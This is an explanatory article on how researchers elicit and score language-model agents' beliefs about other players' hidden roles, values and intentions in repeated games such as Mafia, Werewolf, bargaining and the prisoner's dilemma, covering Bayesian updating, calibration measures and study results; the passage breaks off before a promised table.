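# Do language-model agents keep calibrated beliefs about other agents' hidden intentions over repeated play?

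## Hidden intentions, and what a well-kept belief about them looks like

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses what to do next. The program describes the situation to the model and carries out the model's reply as a message, a bid, a vote or a purchase. Increasingly, the situation includes a second agent that acts for somebody else. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees an agent each to trade their belongings. Each agent had its own briefing on what its owner wanted to sell, what the owner would pay and how to bargain. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and nobody stepped in once trading had begun. A sequel with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September 2026.

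An agent haggling over a bicycle doesn't know the lowest price the seller would take. It has to infer that price from offers and talk, and if it meets the same seller again, it can also draw on how the last deal went. In repeated play, the same parties meet over several rounds. Each round gives evidence about what the other side is hiding, and how one side acts in one round can change how the other acts in the next.

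According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times, Anthropic is weighing how wary an agent should be of an AI on the other side of a negotiation. A person familiar with the work said the company wants its agents to be sceptical but not over-suspicious. In terms of probability, this means it wants calibrated beliefs, which are true about as often as the agent's confidence in them implies.

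"Belief" here has the narrow meaning that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) takes from game theory, where a belief is a set of probabilities over the things a player cannot see, sufficient for choosing the best move. It need not be a belief in the sense debated by philosophers of mind.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers mostly study such beliefs in games, because in a game somebody knows the truth and can check the agent against it.

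In a hidden-role game, a secret minority deceives a majority that tries to identify it. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player version of Werewolf. Three players are werewolves and know one another. The other six, the good side, are a seer, a witch, a hunter and three villagers. At night the werewolves choose a victim, the seer secretly checks one player, and the witch, who sees whom the werewolves attacked, may save that player or poison someone. When the hunter dies, they may shoot another player. By day the survivors speak in turn and vote to expel one player. The good side wins when no werewolves remain, and the werewolves win when the two sides are equal in number. Mafia is much the same game with different role names.

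In a negotiation, the hidden information is usually about money. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent bargains over a single price with a simulated buyer or seller. The two sides alternate offers, each with a message, until one side accepts, one walks away, or the rounds run out. Each side has a reservation value, the worst price it would accept. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would take as little as $80, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If the seller needs $110, no price works for both, and the right move is to walk away.

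Repeated matrix games are the simplest of the tests. A payoff matrix is a table of what each player earns for every combination of moves. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs used in *Skill Issue* (2026). In each cell, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
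| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whether its partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Over many rounds, a partner may answer a defection with defections of its own, so a player's best choice depends on what kind of partner it has. In *Skill Issue*, the players meet for ten rounds and exchange free-form messages before each move, in which they can make promises or lie. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly affect the payoffs or commit anyone to a move.

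### Four kinds of hidden fact

These games hide different sorts of thing, and the differences decide what counts as good evidence.

The game software assigns each player a *role* at the start, and the role stays the same until the end. Players can make a sensible first guess about each other's roles from the rules. A villager in the nine-player game knows that three of the other eight players are werewolves, so before anyone has spoken, each of those eight is a werewolf with probability 3/8.

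A *private value* is a limit or preference, such as a reservation value. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated counterpart also has a hidden urgency level and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Its offers provide evidence of all three, though its messages can be uninformative.

A *strategy* is a rule for choosing moves. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a colleague (2026) have a model play the prisoner's dilemma against five strategies without naming any of them to the model. One always cooperates, one always defects and one picks at random. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Grim cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects. As long as the model keeps cooperating, tit for tat, grim and the strategy that always cooperates behave identically, and only a defection by the model would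 distinguish them. Until then, an agent should remain unsure which of the three it faces, and assigning a low probability to the true strategy is not a mistake, because the agent does not yet have the evidence to raise it.

An *intention* is a planned action, and it can change during a game. In each round of the games in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every agent writes a private plan, announces publicly what it will do, and then acts. In the games with the most deception, most broken announcements followed a private plan to break them. But when GPT-5.2 played the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed a plan to deceive. Judging by the written plans, the rest were changes of course, so even a perfect reader of those plans would not have predicted them.

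Most tests score the first three kinds. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, observes that existing hidden-information tests assign a role or deal a hand once and never change it. His own test is a chess variant in which a player may, from the fourth turn on, secretly change which piece is royal and must be protected, and may change it again later. Such tests are probably scarce because a changeable intention needs a new record of the truth at every point where someone might ask about it, whereas a role needs only a single entry in the game's records.

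### Revising a belief in proportion to the evidence

Suppose an agent works with a partner who makes a promise every round. One partner in five is an exploiter, who keeps a promise half the time. The others are reliable and keep 95% of their promises.

That last figure, 0.2, is the *prior*: the probability that this partner is an exploiter before any evidence has come in. The *likelihood* is the probability of an observed event under each hypothesis. For a kept promise it is 0.5 if the partner is an exploiter and 0.95 if not. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence:

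P(exploiter | kept) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.10 / 0.86 ≈ 0.116

A broken promise has likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.05:

P(exploiter | broken) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.714

A broken promise should change the belief much more than a kept one. Exploiters also keep many promises, so a kept promise is only weak evidence of reliability, but an exploiter is ten times as likely as a reliable partner to break one. The posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next. After two kept promises, the probability that the partner is an exploiter falls to 0.065, and if the third promise is broken, it rises to 0.409.

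That number is a reference posterior, the answer that Bayes' rule gives when the partner's behaviour is fully specified. Comparing an agent's estimates with it can reveal two opposite errors. An agent whose estimate is still 0.1 after the broken promise is *anchoring*, or staying too close to an early belief despite later evidence. It has treated the broken promise as only 1.6 times as likely from an exploiter as from a non-exploiter. An agent that leaps to 0.9 has treated it as 130 times as likely. If one more kept promise then sends that agent back down to 0.1, where Bayes' rule gives 0.27, it is *flip-flopping*, or moving back and forth by more than the evidence justifies. The size of a move isn't enough to identify an error, since the correct update after the broken promise is itself large, from 0.065 to 0.409.

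All this relies on knowing the likelihoods. Nobody knows how much more likely a werewolf is than a villager to say "I find Casey suspicious", so for most conversation no reference posterior exists. A result from economics gives a partial way round this. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved that if someone follows Bayes' rule, their beliefs move, on average, by as much as their uncertainty falls. They measure movement by the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p). In the promise example, the average movement in the first round is 0.043 (a small step 86% of the time and a big one 14% of the time), and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.16 to an average of 0.117. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty when an agent's beliefs keep swinging without settling, and is smaller than the fall when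 an agent ends up very sure after hardly moving.

The test needs only the stated probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record can be enough to establish that an agent is flip-flopping, if its probabilities swing enough, but establishing that an agent is anchoring takes many records, however small the movements in each. In the data they examined, human forecasters of geopolitical events moved their probabilities about 20% too much.

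Language models have shown both tendencies outside games, depending on the task. *Martingale Score* (2025), one of several attempts to measure them, uses forecasting questions and online debates to test for entrenchment, which is closely related to anchoring. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models came closer to Bayes' rule but that every model tested updated too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, ruled out entrenchment in models that were searching for the best candidate in a series of experiments. Experimental data isn't meant to deceive, so neither result carries over directly to partners with something to hide.

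### When recent events deserve more weight

If the partner's type is fixed, the order of events should not affect an agent's final belief. After two kept promises and a broken one, the belief should be 0.409 whatever the order, because the agent multiplies the same three likelihoods. An agent whose final answer depends on the order has made a mistake. Language models make this mistake. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that their updates were only partly independent of the order of the evidence.

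Partners can change, though, if they receive new instructions or their operator swaps the underlying model. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance between rounds that the partner's type is redrawn from the original mix of one exploiter to four reliable partners. Before each new promise, the belief that the partner is an exploiter should then move a fifth of the way back towards 0.2, so older evidence counts for less.

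| Order of events | Partner's type | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, kept, broken | Fixed | 0.116 | 0.065 | 0.409 |
| Broken, kept, kept | Fixed | 0.714 | 0.568 | 0.409 |
| Kept, kept, broken | Can change | 0.116 | 0.075 | 0.526 |
| Broken, kept, kept | Can change | 0.714 | 0.453 | 0.262 |

The same three events now support beliefs that differ by a factor of two. The lower half of the table uses the model from Yu and Cohen's *Sequential effects* (2008). They used it to explain why people respond to runs and streaks in random sequences. Their subjects behaved as if the world had roughly a one-in-four chance of changing at each step. Yu and Cohen showed that in such a world, the Bayesian answer is close to a running average that gives older observations less weight. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) explains that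 an ideal observer discounts old observations faster when changes are more frequent.

Whether favouring recent events, or recency, is an error depends on what is assumed about the partner, and experimenters do not always make that assumption plain to the agent. Sobotka and colleagues report that the internal representations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B give extra weight to the first and the latest observations. The opponents in their matrix games followed a fixed strategy, which nominally makes both tendencies mistakes. But the sample prompt they print includes a warning that players may adapt over the rounds, which is some reason to favour recent rounds, though not the first.

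### Calibration, accuracy and winning

An agent's beliefs are *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out to be true. One case can hardly show this, because the partner in the example either is an exploiter or is not, and a probability of 0.409 is compatible with both. Checking that probability requires many partners with the same record, about 41% of whom should turn out to be exploiters.

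Accuracy is a different matter, the share of cases in which the agent's best guess is right. A villager who gives every other player a probability of 3/8 at the start of each game of Werewolf is perfectly calibrated and has found nobody out. In the same way, an agent that says 0.2 about every partner, whatever the partner does, will be right about the population and useless about individuals. Calibration over all cases together can therefore hide complete anchoring, which is why a good test also looks at how beliefs respond to particular evidence. (The scoring formulas, which reward calibration and informative guesses together, come in the next section.)

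The opposite error, where an agent is much surer than its record warrants, is easy to find. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) questioned agents privately after every public message in 30 Russian-language games of Mafia played by a DeepSeek model. When agents on the majority side put their confidence in another player's role at 80% or more, that confidence averaged 89.6%, but they were right only 61.4% of the time. Their judgments may still be useful for picking out suspects, but the probabilities they gave were much too high.

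Winning is even less direct evidence that an agent's beliefs are accurate. Gao and colleagues point out that in Werewolf, a teammate's blunder can make a sound decision lose, and an opponent's can make a poor one win. In TERMS-Bench, the strongest of 13 agents closed nearly every deal that could be closed, but they differed in how well they had read the other side. When the two sides' limits do not overlap, closing a deal is a failure. In one of Joshi's chess games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite assigned a 70% probability to one square as the location of the opponent's hidden royal piece, 20% to another, and zero to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won the game.

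An agent's moves are no more reliable than its results as evidence of what it believes. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Its moves alone don't show whether it kept expecting defection because of that one round or correctly worked out that the partner would cooperate regardless, which would make constant defection the most profitable choice.

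## How beliefs are elicited and scored

A language model in a game produces moves and messages, but not the probabilities it assigns to other agents' hidden intentions. Experimenters have to ask the model for these probabilities or decode them from its internal workings, and every method can distort the result.

### Asking the agent

The simplest way to elicit a belief is to ask for it in the same response as the move, so that both come from the same context. On each turn of his chess games, Joshi has the model return a move and a short list of squares. The model gives each square a probability that the opponent's royal piece stands there, and a leftover probability covers all the other pieces. But having to write down where the royal piece might be may change which move the model chooses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that asking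 people for their beliefs can also change what they do next.

Asking for two things at once also makes format errors more likely. In Joshi's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer on 85.6% of its first 25 moves in a game, but on only 47.8% of the next 25. Scores from the middle of a game therefore cover only the roughly half of moves where the model followed the format.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) ask for the model's belief in a separate call, after it has chosen its action. The second call presents the same situation without revealing the action, so the model cannot tailor the belief to justify what it did. However, the two calls may not describe quite the same problem. In the paper's poker and dice games, the belief prompt assumes an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the action prompt does not describe the opponent at all, so any disagreement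 between belief and action may come from the prompts. The belief prompt also sets out the calculation in three steps, so the answer partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

After each public message in a game, Karpov and colleagues' MafiaScope system copies every living agent's conversation, adds a question to the copy (such as who looks most suspicious or what role each player has), and stores the answer in a separate log. The agent that continues playing never receives the question or the answer. Karpov and colleagues searched 113,794 messages in the saved histories of 471 games for traces of the questions and found none.

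The MafiaScope paper also reports 240 games with a DeepSeek model, half with questions and half without. The Mafia won 84 of the 120 games with questions and 89 of the 120 without, a difference well within chance (p = 0.565). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer Mafia wins with questions to 7 points more. However, the case for the method rests mainly on its design, and the comparison is a check that the questions didn't affect play. MafiaScope can optionally include an agent's earlier answers in later questions, which could anchor the later answers even though it doesn't affect play.

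Some studies infer a model's confidence from its reasoning instead of asking for it. *Martingale Score* uses a second model, GPT-4o, to rate how strongly each step of the first model's reasoning supports a conclusion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two human raters who scored small samples agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). These ratings measure the confidence a reader would infer from the text, which may differ from the confidence the model would state.

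Even when the question is direct, the answer format affects the measured belief. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for the probability of an everyday hypothesis before and after a single new sentence. When asked for one number, models often answered at the very ends of the scale. When asked instead for five candidate estimates with weights, they did so less often in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. The format also changed how far the answers moved, from 13.7 points less to 0.5 points more, when the average update was only 16 to 29 points. An agent that starts at 100% cannot move up, so evidence for the hypothesis will seem to have no effect on it.

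### Decoding a belief from activations

Sobotka and colleagues had models play hundreds of games in which the experimenters knew the hidden fact. They recorded each model's middle-layer activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, at the last token of the prompt, just before the model acted. They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the hidden fact from these activations and tested it on games left out of its training. In four of five comparisons, the beliefs decoded from the activations were closer to the truth than the models' own statements about the same situation.

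Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the classifier, rather than the model, was doing the inference by training the same kind of classifier directly on the information in the prompt. The new classifier did almost as well at estimating how often an opponent played each move, which amounts to counting, but stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type, which takes more than counting. So at least some of the inference had taken place inside the model.

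A second objection is harder to answer. Yamin and colleagues note that such classifiers learn from the true answers, which adds outside information and makes it unclear whose belief the output represents. This is a particular problem for calibration, because training on true outcomes rewards calibration and so tends to make a classifier calibrated on similar games. Good calibration in a decoded belief may therefore come mostly from the classifier. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which excludes most commercial models.

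Yamin and colleagues propose a test of stated beliefs that needs only the model's outputs. If a stated belief contains everything the agent knows about the hidden fact, its actions should reveal nothing further. For example, among cases where a villager gives another player a 40% chance of being a werewolf, the players it votes against should not turn out to be werewolves more often than those it spares. If they do, the villager knew more than it said. The test also requires the agent's choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. An agent can pass the first part by acting and reporting at random, so the test needs both. On medical diagnosis tasks in early 2026, models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, though little in the strongest models.

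### Why unstable answers look like changes of mind

An agent can give different answers to the same question at the same point in a game. Karpov and colleagues took nine saved states from five games of Mafia and asked the agent five times at each one whom it suspected. The five answers from each state form ten pairs, or 90 in total, and in 42 of them the agent named different main suspects.

| Phase of the game | Saved states | Pairs that disagreed |
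|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

During introductions an agent has almost no evidence. If it suspects everyone about equally, a tiny difference in the scores changes who ranks first, so the underlying probabilities may have been steadier than the count suggests. But three saved states are too few to establish that answers become more stable later.

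This kind of instability can be mistaken for repeated changes of mind. Suppose an agent's belief that its partner is an exploiter stays at 0.2, but its reports contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared difference between two successive reports will average 0.02. Augenblick and Rabin show that, in general, independent reporting errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the apparent excess movement at each step. Over ten reports, this agent's total movement will average 0.18, while a Bayesian who started at 0.2 and ended up certain would average only 0.16.

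Asking the model more than once at each point makes it possible to correct this distortion. The average squared difference between repeated answers at the same state is 2σ², so it estimates how much to subtract. Averaging five answers cuts the distortion to a fifth. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, removes most of the randomness but leaves the effects of wording. However, Augenblick and Rabin reasonably point out that large fluctuations in the belief itself are a failure of rationality and should count as one.

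### What to compare a belief with

The most direct way to score a belief is to compare it with the hidden fact. Karpov and colleagues' game software stores every player's role, and Joshi's records every secret transfer of royal status, so beliefs can be checked at any moment in either game. With enough cases, this comparison measures accuracy and calibration. It cannot show whether a particular revision was the right size, because an agent can update sensibly and still be wrong about a given partner.

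The score also doesn't show whether a better prediction was possible. In Joshi's game, once the rules stopped giving the answer away, no predictor he tried reliably beat a uniform guess against his rule-based opponent, not even a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state. A model's predictions in this game therefore count as a failure only if they do worse than the uniform guess.

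A reference posterior lets us judge a single belief revision, but it depends on an assumption about how the other player behaves. Kingston and colleagues assume equilibrium play, in which neither player could gain by switching to another strategy. They compute an approximate equilibrium for each game and use Bayes' rule to work out what each move would reveal about the opponent's hidden cards or dice. The result is exact when the opponent plays that way. But one of their four opponents always bets, so its bets reveal nothing about its card, whereas an equilibrium player's bets usually reveal something. An agent that correctly recognized this would lose marks for reporting beliefs that reflect it.

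Simulations avoid the problem because the experimenter writes the process that generates the evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) compares seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with a Bayesian reasoner as evidence arrives over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantity and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but they did not reliably use this to make better predictions of what would happen next. An agent may therefore judge a partner's type well and still predict the partner's next move poorly, so the two need separate scores.

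Sometimes only the direction of the right update is known. Jhang's sentences come with human judgments of whether each should raise or lower the probability, but not by how much. He can therefore tell when a model updates in the wrong direction, but he makes no claim about whether models update too little or too much.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) argues for first checking whether a model's numbers are probabilities at all. The test is whether the model is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that all look fair by its own numbers but together lose money for certain. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that its partner is an exploiter and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it is not. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the partner is an exploiter, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if not. It would spend $1.20 on the two tickets and get back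 exactly $1. Such an agent has no single probability to compare with a posterior. The check involves asking for the related probabilities both in separate conversations and together in one, since a model may be consistent within a conversation but not across conversations.

### Scoring a single belief

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if not:

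Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose the right probability, given the evidence, is q. An agent that says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no agent can reduce without more evidence. The second is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q. Because this penalty is zero only at p = q, an agent does best by reporting the right probability. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

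Bayes' rule gives a 0.409 probability that the partner who kept two promises and broke the third is an exploiter. The table compares five agents facing many partners with this record.

| Agent | Stated probability | Distance from the posterior | Expected Brier score | Score if its own probability were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.409 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Anchored after two kept promises | 0.1 | 0.309 | 0.337 | 0.09 |
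| Leaps after the broken promise | 0.9 | 0.491 | 0.483 | 0.09 |
| Never updates | 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.285 | 0.16 |
| Always says 50% | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

The perfect Bayesian barely beats an agent that always says 50%, because three promises give little evidence of the partner's intentions. Scores from single cases are even more misleading. When the partner is an exploiter, which happens 41% of the time, the anchored agent, at 0.9, scores better than the Bayesian (0.01 against 0.349). It takes about 40 partners with this record before the Bayesian's average lead over the anchored agent is twice its standard error. Comparing the anchored agent's belief with the reference posterior reveals its error on the first partner.

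A Brier score means little without the score of an uninformed agent on the same cases. In Joshi's game, a uniform guess scored 0.020 at the moments when the model captured a piece. That is far better than the Bayesian's 0.242 in the promise example, even though the guess contains no information about which piece is royal. It scores well because the opponent has many pieces and nearly all of them are ordinary, so a small probability for each is nearly always close to the truth.

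The choice of uninformed agent also affects how well a model appears to do. Kingston and colleagues use two: one spreads its probability evenly over all the possibilities, and the other starts from the odds of the deal and never updates. On average, the three models they tested, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, came closer to the posterior than the first agent but not as close as the second. If the first agent had been the only baseline, the models would have seemed to be learning something from their opponents' play. Joshi had to remove the opening moves for a related reason. The king must still be the royal piece until each side's fourth turn, so a model that has read the rules gains an advantage over the uniform guess without inferring anything. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite appeared to tie with the uniform guess when those moves were included, but did worse than it when they were removed.

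*Binned calibration error* looks only at calibration. It sorts the answers into ranges of stated probability, such as 40–60%, and compares the average stated probability in each range with the share of cases that turned out true. The gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each range, are then added up:

Binned error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average stated probability − share true|

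The MafiaScope agents' answers at 80% confidence or more make up one such bin, with a gap of 28 points.

Binned error can miss miscalibration because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. Suppose an agent says 42% and 58% equally often, and both forecasts fall in the same bin. If the fact is true 58% of the time when the agent says 42%, and 42% of the time when it says 58%, then the average forecast and the actual frequency are both 50%. The binned error is zero, even though the agent gives the lower probability to the group where the fact is more often true. Kingston and colleagues decline to report binned error for this reason. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but each bin would hold fewer cases, and the gap between forecast and frequency in a bin with few cases is mostly chance.

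When a hidden fact has more than two possible values, such as a card or a secret word, *total variation distance* compares the whole stated distribution with the reference:

Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |stated probability − reference probability|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. With two possibilities, it is the difference between the probabilities the distributions give to either one, as in the table's third column. Kingston and colleagues prefer it to Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory, which becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other allows. Language models do this often enough to make the divergence unusable without an arbitrary correction. However, total variation distance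 hardly separates a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%, a difference that matters a great deal to an agent about to bet on it.

A score can also be an artefact of the format. Kingston and colleagues withhold a belief score if the software could not read enough of the answers, or if the model gave the same belief and action in every situation. They withheld 57 of 180 scores, all in two games without chance events, mostly because play repeated itself, so the model faced only one situation.

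### Scoring the path of a belief

An agent that plays many rounds with a partner produces a series of beliefs, and the series can reveal faults that no single belief does. When the experimenter knows the likelihoods, the natural test is to compare each update with the one Bayes' rule requires. This is easiest in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

Observed update = ln(p after / (1 − p after)) − ln(p before / (1 − p before))

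Expected update = ln(P(event | exploiter) / P(event | reliable))

A kept promise should move the log odds by ln(0.5 / 0.95) = −0.64, and a broken one by ln(0.5 / 0.05) = +2.30, whatever the belief was before. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between observed and expected updates over many cases:

BCC = correlation(observed updates, expected updates)

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* introduced the measure. The paper took both kinds of update from the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, including the model's own likelihoods for the evidence, so the measure tested whether the model was consistent with itself. Sobotka and colleagues adapted it to stated and decoded beliefs in games. In their matrix games, the likelihoods come from the actual strategies of the possible opponents, so a high score means the updates were correct as well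 as consistent.

Correlation does not measure the size of an agent's updates. An agent that moves exactly half as far as it should on every promise has a correlation of 1, yet after two kept promises and a broken one its belief is 0.294 instead of 0.409. The slope of the regression line through the same points does reflect size, and is 1 for a Bayesian and 0.5 for this agent. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the Llama 3 family, the original study found a correlation of 0.74 but a slope of only 0.46, so the model's updates mostly went in the right direction but covered less than half the distance they should have. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because the evidence sentences were much less likely as text than the answers were.

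The correlation and slope can mislead even when considered together. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Suppose an agent likewise updates twice as much as it should after a kept promise and half as much as it should after a broken one. Its correlation is still 1, because there are only two kinds of event, and its slope is 0.83. These scores suggest a nearly Bayesian agent that is slightly too cautious, although every update is wrong by a factor of two. Averaging the updates separately for kept and broken promises would reveal the errors.

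Log odds also magnify small changes near 0% and 100%. A move from 98% to 99% changes the log odds more than a kept promise does, though it may only be rounding. Answers of 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so an experimenter has to drop or adjust them, and Jhang's results suggest that this can affect many answers.

For ordinary conversation nobody knows the likelihoods, and the tests have to rely on the beliefs alone. The basic rule is that today's belief should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. An agent that expects to be more suspicious tomorrow already has a reason to be more suspicious today. Before the first promise in the example, the belief is 0.2. It will fall to 0.116 with probability 0.86 or rise to 0.714 with probability 0.14, and the average of these is

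0.86 × 0.116 + 0.14 × 0.714 = 0.2

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. The rule concerns averages over everything that might happen, so beliefs can move steadily in one direction during a single game without breaking it. The average must also include every kind of partner, because a good agent's suspicion should rise on average when its partner is an exploiter.

*Martingale Score* turns the rule into a regression. It fits a line to the change in belief against the starting belief,

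change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

and takes the slope M as the score. A Bayesian's slope should be zero. A positive one means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the agent drifts further towards whatever it already thought. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions, and this is per step of reasoning, so it can build up. Across the forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

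Those models were mostly reasoning over material they already had, so the result shows more about how they treat their own first thoughts than about how they would treat a partner's next move. Reporting noise probably doesn't explain the result, because a report that is too high by accident will usually come down next time, which pushes M below zero. If reports have a standard deviation of 0.25, partly due to independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors alone lower M by 0.16. Noise can therefore hide entrenchment in this test and look like flip-flopping in a test of movement.

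*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale rule differently, to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers as it conditions on more of its own output. That output adds no outside information, so the probabilities should not drift on average. The paper builds on 2024 work by Falck and colleagues, who found that language models broke the rule in simple synthetic experiments.

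Augenblick and Rabin's test follows from the same rule. For a belief that goes from p to p′,

movement = (p′ − p)²

fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)

and a line of algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

Since p′ equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero, and expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. The first promise confirms it:

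| | Probability | Belief afterwards | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 0.86 | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.057 |
| Promise broken | 0.14 | 0.714 | 0.264 | −0.044 |
| Average | | | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The two columns have to match only on average. They differ in each row, and a broken promise even makes the agent less certain.

For a set of games, the test divides the average excess movement by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement reaches at least 3. If the agent's belief about a partner starts at 0.2 and the partner's type is eventually revealed, that partner contributes 0.16 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 19 partners. A single record fails only if the agent's belief swings widely and repeatedly. For example, an agent that starts at 50%, drops to 10% and then swings between 10% and 90% four times has a movement of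 2.72. A Bayesian who starts at 50% would exceed 2.69 at most one time in twenty.

When p is exactly 0.5, the right-hand side is zero whatever happens next, so the test cannot detect a bad update from that belief. Many experiments start at 0.5, with two equally likely types of opponent.

A more serious limitation is that an agent that ignores all evidence still passes. Its beliefs never move and it never becomes more certain, so both sides are zero. Adding the truth as a last step helps, because the squared jump from the final belief to the outcome is the Brier score. A calibrated agent's Brier score should equal its remaining uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is the last column of the table of five agents. The anchored agent at 0.1 fails this test, with an expected score of 0.09 and an actual score of 0.337. But the agent that always says 0.2 still passes, because its expected and actual scores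 over the whole population are both 0.16. Only a comparison with a better-informed agent or a reference posterior will show that it has ignored the evidence.

All the martingale tests assume that the hidden fact does not change. If the partner's type has a one-in-five chance of being redrawn between rounds, a belief of 0.714 that the partner is an exploiter should fall to 0.611 before any new evidence arrives. This predictable drop is correct, but the movement test will count it as flip-flopping. To use the test on a partner that can change, an experimenter has to keep asking about a fixed moment, such as what type the partner was in round three.

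## Hidden-role games: how well suspicions match the roles, and how accusations move them

Experiments with hidden-role games have measured both how well agents' suspicions match the true roles and how far a single accusation moves them.

### How close the suspicions come to the truth

Karpov and colleagues ran 30 Mafia games in Russian with a DeepSeek model. Agents asked to guess another player's role could answer "Unknown" instead, and during the introductions that open each game, agents on the majority side did so 91.6% of the time.

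Caution is sensible at that point, since nobody has done anything yet. But one in three of these assessments concerned a Mafia player, so an agent that understood the rules could have given each of the six others a probability of about 1/3 of being Mafia. Because "Unknown" is not a probability, we can't tell from the answers whether the agents had worked this out.

During introductions, the agents identified a Mafia player in 13 of 842 chances, a *recall* of 1.5%. An "Unknown" answer counts as a miss, so this low figure mostly reflects reluctance to guess. By the second full round, recall had risen to 62.5% (125 of 200).

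That rise overstates what the agents learned from conversation. Only 20 of the 30 games lasted into the second round, and by then some players were out, which left fewer suspects. One of the roles is a sheriff, who in most versions of Mafia secretly checks a player each night, so some correct answers may have come from the sheriff's checks. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so an agent that called everyone Mafia would score 100%.

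When these agents did commit to a guess, they were far too confident, as were the agents in two other batches of games. In the table, a confident guess is one made with at least 80% confidence.

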